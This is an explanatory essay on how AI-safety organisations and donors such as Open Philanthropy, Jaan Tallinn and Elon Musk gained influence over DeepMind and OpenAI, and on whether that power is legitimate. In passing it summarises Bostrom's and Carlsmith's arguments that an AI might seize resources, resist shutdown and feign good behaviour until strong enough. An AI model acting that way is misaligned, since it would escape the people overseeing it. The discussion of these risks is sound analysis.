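# How AI-safety organisations and their funders gained power over AI development

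## What the charge of power-seeking means

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and donors who work mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the early 2000s it was small and had little money. Since then its members have acquired large philanthropic budgets, seats on company boards, shares in AI companies, government posts and funds for election campaigns. Critics charge that the community seeks power over how companies and governments develop AI, and that it has no right to that power. Some members of the community accept part of this charge.

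The critics object for different reasons. In a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026, one of President Trump's political advisers wrote that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, "built the AI-doom pipeline", as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects that effective altruism and related ideas receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies. The adviser's charge of spreading fear about AI and Williams's charge of closeness to the firms that build it can hardly both fit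 everyone concerned, though each may fit some of them.

### The movement, its main funder and the labs

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Many adherents later went to work at AI companies, believing that AI could greatly benefit humanity but could also destroy it.

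Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its proponents argue that if far more people may live in the centuries ahead than live now, a small increase in the chance that they live at all can outweigh large benefits to people alive today. Not every effective altruist accepts this, and people can fear AI without accepting it. Someone who expects a catastrophe within twenty years has ordinary reasons to want to prevent it.

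An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the scenario involving AI, machines acquire power and use it to disempower people permanently. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, examined that possibility in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). People in the AI-safety field were already using the term "power-seeking" to describe machines when one of them applied it to the field itself.

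Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so its giving depends heavily on advice from Coefficient Giving's employees. In *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the grantmaker told effective altruists that the new name did not change its relationship with them. It changed its name partly to avoid confusion, as some journalists had thought that Open Philanthropy belonged to OpenAI.

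OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models. People who worried about AI risk helped found all three, and the AI-safety community has argued ever since about whether that was a success or a disaster.

### Three claims in one charge

Power, in this dispute, is the ability to change what labs, governments or the public do. A budget or job title is a resource that becomes power only when someone acts differently because of it.

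People who accuse the community of power-seeking often combine three claims: that it has gained power, that it sought that power, and that its power is illegitimate. None of these implies the others. An heir may gain power without seeking it. A losing candidate seeks power but doesn't get it, and an elected mayor has sought and gained power that most residents consider legitimate.

Whether the community has gained power is a question of cause and effect. The best evidence that it has would be a lab's decision, a law or a shift in public opinion that would probably have gone another way without the community's money, people or arguments. Counts of meetings don't show such an effect. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that ControlAI, which campaigns for binding regulation of AI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and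 that 112 of them have supported its campaign. The endorsements are better evidence than the briefings because they are actions politicians took, but a statute would be much stronger evidence.

A history that recorded only safety advocates' victories would make the charge of power-seeking look true by leaving out their defeats. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, an essay on the community's main forum, LessWrong, lists six political battles at OpenAI, of which safety advocates won two. ("Alignment" is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) The essay concludes that preventing disaster would take far more political power than the community has. Six battles at one company are a small sample, and people can disagree about what counts as a win.

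People can also change the world in a direction they did not want. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more capable, although they had planned to advance safety faster than capability. If he is right, they had plenty of power to change what labs built, but much less power to get the outcome they wanted. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an outsider's critique, likewise describes a "now-influential" set of ideas and a strategy that failed.

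The claim that the community sought power is about the choices its members made. Plans, grant write-ups and recruitment priorities are all relevant, but the strongest evidence is a case in which someone could have pursued the same goal with less influence and chose more. An unplanned windfall or a declined offer of influence would be evidence against the claim. Motive is harder to establish because someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe and someone who wants to be important will both raise money and seek access to decision-makers, so declarations of good intent are weak evidence.

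Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, offered a way to discuss the conduct without guessing at the motive. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", by which he meant that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". He gave six examples:

- raising a lot of money;
- gaining influence within governments and companies;
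- controlling how the values of AI systems take shape;
- favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants;
- keeping research or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from release;
- recruiting high-school and college students.

The term does not imply that anyone is selfish or power-hungry. Ngo wrote that the strategies might be right, and that nobody gets anything done without some structural power-seeking. A food bank that courts donors and lobbies the city council fits the definition on a small scale. The description has force because Ngo thought that the community did more of this than most advocacy groups. He explained why that might be so but did not measure it, so the comparison rests on his judgement as an insider.

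The definition is also a little looser than it looks. It refers to actions that increase power, but five of the six examples are things the community is "trying" to do. A failed attempt is still evidence of seeking power, but even a long list of attempts cannot show that the community has gained power or runs anything.

Ngo said the same description applies to big companies, especially AI companies, and that he had left them aside because everybody already expects them to seek power. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) extends the suspicion to every camp in the debate. Many of the accusers have interests of their own. The Trump administration wants to prevent AI regulation, Nolan and Forlini write, and the Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" had invested in an AI company. Accusers with such interests may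 still be right, but a useful test of power-seeking has to cover a chipmaker's lobbyist as well as a charity's.

Whether power is illegitimate is a moral and political judgement that depends partly on facts. Power is legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to accept it, such as consent, fair procedure or accountability. Applying that standard means asking whether donors disclosed what they paid for, whether the people affected could object or remove whoever made the decision, and whether members of the community kept the rules they urged on others. Being right about the danger would not by itself make their power legitimate, just as a doctor who correctly diagnoses a stranger still needs permission to operate. Nor would bad motives by themselves make it illegitimate, since a legislator's vote is valid even if the legislator is vain.

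Ngo's later criticism is mainly about accountability. In *What just happened?* he argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals cannot be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them to account. He therefore doubts that alignment researchers are fit for power, though he thinks well of their intentions. In the same essay he calls them more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of comparable size.

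Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raises a different worry in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, that "we conquered much more than we can defend". He fears that a movement that gathers money and prestige for a good cause, with no means of guarding them, will lose them to people who want them for something else. On this view, the danger comes from whoever holds the power next, and the good character of its first holders offers little protection.

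### Five channels of influence

The community has had influence through grants, people, ownership and board seats, expert advice, and election money. These work differently and leave different kinds of evidence.

A donor can use grants to decide which work exists without giving orders to anyone, and this influence can extend well beyond the laboratory. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer on the rival camps for journalists about to start covering AI, Justen discloses, to his credit, that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, "a major player in this story". His disclosure shows how one donor can support both the participants in a debate and some of the people who explain it to the public.

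People carry influence with them when they move from the community's organisations into jobs where they help make decisions. Carlsmith, for example, joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019, came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, and left for Anthropic in 2025. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. His career involves two of Ngo's examples, influence within companies and the shaping of AI values. It does not show that Open Philanthropy placed him at Anthropic, and Carlsmith wrote that he spoke only for himself.

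Ownership and board seats differ from the other channels because they confer formal rights. A director, unlike an adviser, can vote to dismiss a chief executive. Shares also produce wealth that their owners can give away or spend on politics. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) predicts that Anthropic's first public sale of shares will send billions of dollars to effective altruism. Commercial success can also bring access. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) calls that strategy deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Ngo's example of unreleased research and model weights also mostly belongs here, because whoever controls a lab decides what it releases.

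Expert advice matters because few officials know much about frontier AI. An adviser has no vote, but can determine which dangers a minister hears about and which remedies look practical. This kind of influence is the hardest to trace, because a good adviser may recommend what the minister would have chosen anyway.

Election money is the easiest kind of influence to trace, at least where the law requires disclosure. Even small donors can organise. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman urged readers to give to a candidate's campaign and estimated that donations in the first 24 hours would do about 20% more good than later ones, because they would help generate favourable press. He also told anyone who might want a government job to read a section on career considerations before donating, presumably because a political donation can count against an applicant and so make it harder to gain influence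 from inside government.

### A community without a membership list

AI safety has no membership list. Habryka describes a loose social movement guided by its mood and by whichever thinker has the most prestige at the time, and he would feel better about it if it had formal membership and something like courts. Effective altruism overlaps with AI safety but also covers global poverty and animal welfare, and a growing number of people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

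Without a list of members, affiliation is easy to assert or deny. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and counts its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the very first effective altruists. Amodei insists that he is not a member, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said of the label in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", as Curi and Caputo recount. Because critics have a reason to stretch the label and executives preparing a share sale have a reason to drop it, records of who paid whom, who hired whom and who holds a vote are better evidence than either group's claims.

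The line between AI safety and the AI industry is just as blurred. Habryka, an insider, guesses that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by his own sense of their talent, work at frontier labs. If that is even roughly right, it could mean either that the community took control of the labs or that the labs took control of the community. Habryka leans towards the second explanation, and thinks the companies' incentives have strongly influenced the field's sense of how hard alignment is.

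The community also disagrees about what its power is for. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the wider argument over AI as a contest among many factions. The safety camp contains several of its own. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. The sharpest division is over the labs. Carlsmith joined one, while Alfour's group wants governments to bind them by law. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (The Public's Radio) that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

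Close colleagues disagree about these questions too. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping AI too much, while the sophisticated people she knows worry a great deal about over-regulation. She also thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, but some people around her see the public as a "wild and crazy god" that one might awaken. Anyone who sees the public that way will find it awkward to justify a claim to power by the public's consent.

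## 2000 to 2015: Safety advocates and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

AI-safety advocates have preferred to persuade a few capable people before the public since the field began. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He initially wanted to build a superhuman AI and only later began to warn people about one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists "The Plan to Singularity" and a programming language for creating such a machine among his early projects. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's mission shifted over the following decade from creating a friendly AI to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one.

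The fear rested on an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until nobody could correct the newest machine or switch it off. If that is right, a single laboratory might settle the outcome quickly. It would therefore be useful to work out beforehand how to give a machine safe goals, and to know the people who would be in the laboratory. Public opinion would matter little, so the institute needed programmers, mathematicians and funders.

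Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, reached similar conclusions inside a university, and he also started with the support of one rich man. James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers, heard him speak about existential risk and was "blown away", according to a veteran of Bostrom's institute quoted in *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. By the time the institute closed in April 2024, after 19 years, Bostrom's ideas had reached the heads of the largest AI companies. In its parting statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty that housed it, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

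Besides lacking money, these groups seemed odd to most academics. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, said in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018) that he had looked for bugs in the arguments of "a bunch of weird people at the Singularity Institute", found the arguments solid, and lent the group his reputation so that others would listen. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, had heard the same arguments many times but took them seriously only when they came from Tallinn, who was known for practical software. Price and Tallinn then founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees.

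The institute met people like Tallinn at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference held from 2006 to 2012. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director from 2004 to 2009, started the summit, moved the institute to the San Francisco Bay Area, and recruited PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel as a donor.

### DeepMind and its early investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and believed early on that they were dangerous. Hassabis has said that when superintelligence is near, it might be best to stop improving the systems for a while so that the world's best minds can study them.

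Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel around that time, and Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, also lists Tallinn, Elon Musk and the investment firm Horizons Ventures among the company's owners.

Tallinn's fund skipped DeepMind's first round of investment, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on its board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He had doubted the danger from AI until March 2009, when he talked with Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, writes that the DeepMind investment awakened Tallinn's fears. But DeepMind did not exist in March 2009, so his fear probably came first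 and led to the investment.

His stated aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". On the podcast Manifold he added that he wanted a voice in AI companies and kept his stakes small to avoid speeding them up.

This policy makes sense only when a company has more offers of investment than it needs, so that a careful investor displaces a careless one. When offers are scarce, the careful investor's money is extra and helps the company grow faster. Tallinn invested after others had shown interest, so he may well have displaced somebody. Thiel invested when very few people would pay for research on general AI, so his money probably did speed DeepMind up, whatever he intended. There is also a tension between wanting influence and wanting to keep a stake small. A board seat let Tallinn make his views heard, but an owner of 1% of a company cannot stop the other shareholders from selling it.

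DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014 for more than $400 million. As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an AI ethics board. More than two years later, Hassabis still had not named its members. He told Technology Review, for its profile *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that he would probably do so "shortly". He also said that DeepMind was nowhere near anything worrying, so the board was mostly "getting everyone up to speed". Both companies continued to refuse to say who sat on it. DeepMind opened a separate ethics unit in 2017, with Bostrom as an adviser. Its founders spent years asking Google for more independence but did not get it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI group, Google Brain.

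Neither company has pointed to anything it did differently because of the board, though the board may have given good advice in private. Nobody outside could object to the board's decisions or ask for a member's removal. The safety-minded founders had obtained a promise from their buyer but had no means of enforcing it.

### *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference

Later in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that a machine's intelligence doesn't limit the goals it might have, so a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless one. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that a machine might behave well only until it was strong enough to get its way.

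His discussion of races mattered most to the people who would soon found laboratories. If several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, each has a reason to skimp on safety, because a careful team may lose to a careless one. A reader could conclude from this either that nobody should race or that someone trustworthy had better win.

Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Kahn names Bostrom as an influence on Musk, who also helped fund Bostrom's institute.

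In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts charity whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Tegmark said in *The Scouts*, a podcast episode, that the argument over AI had become "completely dysfunctional". Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom were raising alarms, while AI researchers either ignored the subject or felt threatened by it. He put both groups in one hotel and kept reporters out. The guests included Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hassabis, Legg and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who helped start OpenAI later that year.

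The meeting produced an open letter calling for research into safe and beneficial AI. Days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research, and that summer it divided about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, among 37 projects. The sums were small by industry standards, but they made it easier for academics to take up the subject. In 2018 Tallinn said one of the decade's main achievements was that people could now discuss some version of AI safety in public without being ostracised.

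Musk's gift bought no control over any company. Within months he was discussing a laboratory of his own.

### OpenAI as an answer to Google

The founders' emails became public because Musk later sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury trial opened in 2026, The Verge reported. Both sides had reasons to release emails that helped their case, but the founders wrote them years before the dispute, which makes them better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they have said since. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails.

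On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

A month later he proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Open Philanthropy's funder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and when it wasn't clear how to do that, "the 5 of us would decide". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

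Few documents from the period fit Ngo's definition of structural power-seeking as well as this exchange between Altman and Musk. They objected to one company controlling a technology that might remake the world, and proposed that a board of five rich men control it instead. The five never formed that board, so the exchange is evidence of what Altman and Musk wanted, not of power they held. Neither man worked mainly on AI safety, but both had taken up the safety community's argument, and they had money and a taste for competition that most of that community lacked.

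By November, Altman intended to write into the bylaws that nobody could release technology endangering humanity without the board's consent. He and Greg Brockman, another founder, had thought of raising $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) reports that, according to OpenAI, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk still gave several times as much to the new lab as he had to the Future of Life Institute for safety research.

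OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind began before its public launch on 11 December 2015. That day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 Musk was writing that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" was causing him extreme stress. In a message in the trial exhibits at Tech Emails, his co-founders agreed with him that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might "create an AGI dictatorship". According to The Verge, Brockman and Sutskever also came to worry about how much control Musk had.

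What the founders told the public also differed from what they told each other. In a draft of the launch announcement, Musk described a philosophy of spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible". Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent warned him that publishing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that sharing was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. This reasoning is sensible enough, but people who supported OpenAI because of the word "open" had not agreed to it.

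### Did the warnings start the race?

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind find money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss AGI, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) interpreted the tweet as a counter-attack on a man who had come close to accusing Altman of dooming humanity.

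Altman had a motive to needle Yudkowsky, but he also knew first-hand why he had started OpenAI. His account of DeepMind is weaker evidence, because he played no part there. In an email of May 2015 he gave a different reason for acting, Google's lead, but the two explanations are compatible. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had convinced people that it mattered enormously who built the first AGI, and Google's purchase of DeepMind suggested that Google would.

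The documented causes are an introduction to Thiel, investments by people who knew the safety arguments, a conference, and founders who cited the danger as a reason to build. It is much harder to establish what would have happened without them. In a 2023 forum debate, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, the opening post proposed looking at verified grants first, because discussion of everything else easily becomes speculative. That approach would leave out Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel, which cost nothing and may have mattered more than most of the grants.

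DeepMind might well have existed without its early money from Thiel and others. Hassabis and Legg wanted to build AGI before Thiel funded them, and they would presumably have kept looking for investors. That search could have taken a long time in 2010, but it would have been easy a few years later, when neural networks had begun to win image-recognition contests and large companies were competing for the people who understood them. When Brockman listed rival salaries in February 2016, one researcher was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from its AI lab. The early money may have brought DeepMind forward by a few years, but large companies would have spent heavily on machine learning anyway, because they didn't need philosophers to persuade them that AI was important.

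OpenAI is a harder case for the safety advocates. Its founders repeatedly said they created it to keep one company, particularly Google, from controlling AI. Their emails would make little sense without both the fear of what AGI could do and the existence of DeepMind. Someone else might have started a similar lab later, but OpenAI's founding in 2015 looks like a product of the advocates' warnings. It also added a competitor, which Bostrom's argument about races implied would make everyone less careful.

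Defenders of the safety advocates' record answer that who leads AI development matters more than when the race began. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the lead might have gone to companies whose heads saw no problem, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who called fears of dangerous AI "farfetched" in 2016. This argument counts in the community's favour, and it is compatible with Ngo's complaint that alignment researchers did much to make AI more capable. Safety advocates probably changed who led the field and made the race start earlier, but there is little sign that they determined whether there would be one. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much safer the new leaders turned out to be and how valuable the years lost to the earlier start would have been.

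### Why the community stayed friendly with the labs

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander illustrated how strange the relationship between safety advocates and AI companies had come to look by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, and admitted that he did not understand its founders' reasoning. Even so, he favoured safety advocates staying on friendly terms with the companies.

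His main reason was that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the ones that could be shamed. He thought these were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021. If they slowed down, companies such as Facebook would take the lead, and if American regulation slowed all of them, China might. He illustrated the choice with invented dates: superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

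He also had practical reasons for not opposing the labs. They paid for safety teams and let them study the newest models. The field needed to recruit AI researchers, who might come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists if the advocates opposed the labs. A friendly company might also agree to limit the publication of dangerous results, or help draft rules it could accept. He thought the case for turning on the labs was "pretty slim" compared with these benefits.

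The argument depends heavily on its invented dates. Four extra years seem too few to justify handing the lead to someone careless, but thirty might be enough to solve the technical problem, as Alexander conceded. His argument is also too broad, because there is nearly always someone worse behind the leader, so it can justify helping almost any leader or founding almost any new lab. Altman had used a version of it in May 2015, casting Google as the worse developer.

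By funding AI labs, Tallinn had tested the assumption that a careful company will stay careful once it is competing. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He said that people at the labs were worried in private but publicly avoided any step that would address their concerns. Anthropic and other labs he had funded had just declined to sign an open letter from his Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on the largest experiments. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be doing the work.

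The alternative was to go to voters and governments. Alexander pointed out that European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped whole industries, so public pressure can work, for better or worse. Before 2015, while the labs were small and had few lobbyists, nobody in the community mounted such a campaign, and advocates spent those years winning over the people most likely to build superintelligence. A public campaign might have failed, since most people then regarded superintelligence as science fiction.

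## 2015 to 2021: One foundation builds a field and takes a board seat

Before 2015, AI-safety advocates had a few rich sympathisers but no steady source of large donations. Open Philanthropy became that source. Over the next six years it paid for research groups, university centres, career advice and a Washington think tank, and in 2017 it put its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on the board of OpenAI. Karnofsky had come to AI safety from global health, where he had co-founded GiveWell, and he brought its practice of comparing causes with him.

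### How a charity evaluator arrived at AI

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance depended on how many individuals a problem affected and how deeply, and Open Philanthropy counted "reduced odds of global catastrophes" among the possible gains. A cause was neglected if other donors, especially big ones, gave it little attention. It was tractable if a funder had clear ways to contribute to significant progress, a definition that Coefficient Giving still uses.

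AI risk scored very well on importance and neglectedness. A problem that might kill everybody is about as important as a problem can be, and in 2015 hardly anyone was paid to work on it. Its weak point was tractability. In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read Karnofsky a remark he had made in 2014, when he could see a path to doing good in Africa but none to improving the far future. Karnofsky attributed more than half of his change of mind to several more years of thinking about the question and to learning what research people could do. He attributed most of the rest to progress in deep learning, which made it plausible that existing methods might lead to very powerful systems. By 2016, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he rated the cause "reasonable" on tractability and made it a major priority for the year.

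Personal judgement shaped how Open Philanthropy applied its three criteria, and another director might well have used them to choose pandemics but not AI. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. Moskovitz has said that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned AI to him and Tuna. People who received the money also helped to make the case for it. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had partly won Karnofsky over to the cause.

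Funding neglected causes also gives a donor more influence. A donor who gives $5 million a year to fight malaria joins governments and foundations that spend far more. If the same gift goes to a field that previously had a total budget of $5 million, it provides half of the field's funding. A grantmaker that seeks out neglected causes will therefore repeatedly become their largest donor, whether or not it wants the influence. Much of Open Philanthropy's influence in AI safety came about this way, but its influence at OpenAI did not.

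### Thirty million dollars and a vote

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could decide how to spend it. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy's unusually frank write-up of the grant (2017) indicates that the foundation sought power over OpenAI's decisions. It expected the main benefits to come from the partnership "rather than simply from contributing funding", and wrote that the case for the grant depended on the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement in response. It could have served the same cause with less influence by funding the research without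 taking a board seat.

The foundation's staff wanted to be close to one of the few companies or nonprofits that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. They also thought it fairly likely that, if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would affect the outcome far more than any group that worked only on risk. They expected a safety effort inside a leading lab to make the subject more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to work on it. Because they distrusted plans that reached more than ten years ahead, they wanted influence they could use as events unfolded, even without knowing exactly what they would use it for, rather than betting on one line of research.

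Open Philanthropy ended the write-up by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Earlier in the write-up, Open Philanthropy said it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views, but it did not name those advisers. If they included Amodei and Christiano, Open Philanthropy relied partly on the views of two OpenAI employees when it decided to fund OpenAI.

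The disclosure gave critics the facts they needed, and Moskovitz reasonably asks which foundations are more open. But disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The usual remedy is to have someone without the ties make the decision, which was awkward here because the person with the ties ran the grantmaker and was about to take the board seat.

### What did OpenAI get?

The earliest sustained attack came from Ben Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, DeepMind, which had been far enough ahead to slow down and check its work if things became dangerous, lost that freedom once it had a credible rival. OpenAI's published results also helped others who might care less about safety. If the research led nowhere near superintelligence,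 which Hoffman thought likelier, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from the groups working on the real problem. Hoffman noted that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI exceeded its recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley combined.

In a follow-up, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI was getting an endorsement as well as $30 million. Some people thought the sum was cheap for a board seat, because it was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. Hoffman replied that a seller who accepts a trivial sum must be getting something else. He predicted that within a year people would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants and take it for a safety organisation. He added that if the other grantees kept quiet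 about OpenAI's faults, people would take their silence for agreement.

His readers objected. One, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most closely linked the two organisations, suggested that OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a board seat for free, and that charging for the seat made it easier to refuse other applicants. She also argued that a grant to one group need not be a snub to the others. Another reader pointed out that having a billion dollars pledged is different from having the money.

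The second reader was right. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* puts the company's total cash donations as a nonprofit at $137 million. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about 22% of that. Musk gave about $38 million, according to PBS News' *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial pitting him*. The price was therefore not trivial, and Hoffman's inference fails because it assumed that it was. But his other objection gets stronger, because a donor who supplies a fifth of a lab's cash has helped the lab to grow.

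Moskovitz has answered this objection. He looked through messages from the time, talked to Karnofsky, and concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner, or that the other early donors would have given more. He hoped that the grant had slowed AI down, and gave "effectively 0%" to the idea that OpenAI might never have started without it. He is clearly right on that last point, since OpenAI had launched 15 months before the grant. The rest is harder to accept on his word, because he and Karnofsky had made the decision themselves. Money that lets a laboratory put off its next fundraising also pays for more experiments in the meantime, and any of those might produce the result that impresses the next investor.

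Karnofsky's own defence, in the interview with Patel, was that faster progress in AI is bad but not the only consideration. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. This repeats the argument that a competitor would have been worse, and it has the same weakness. He added that the grant differed from general support for OpenAI because it bought a part in the lab's early decisions.

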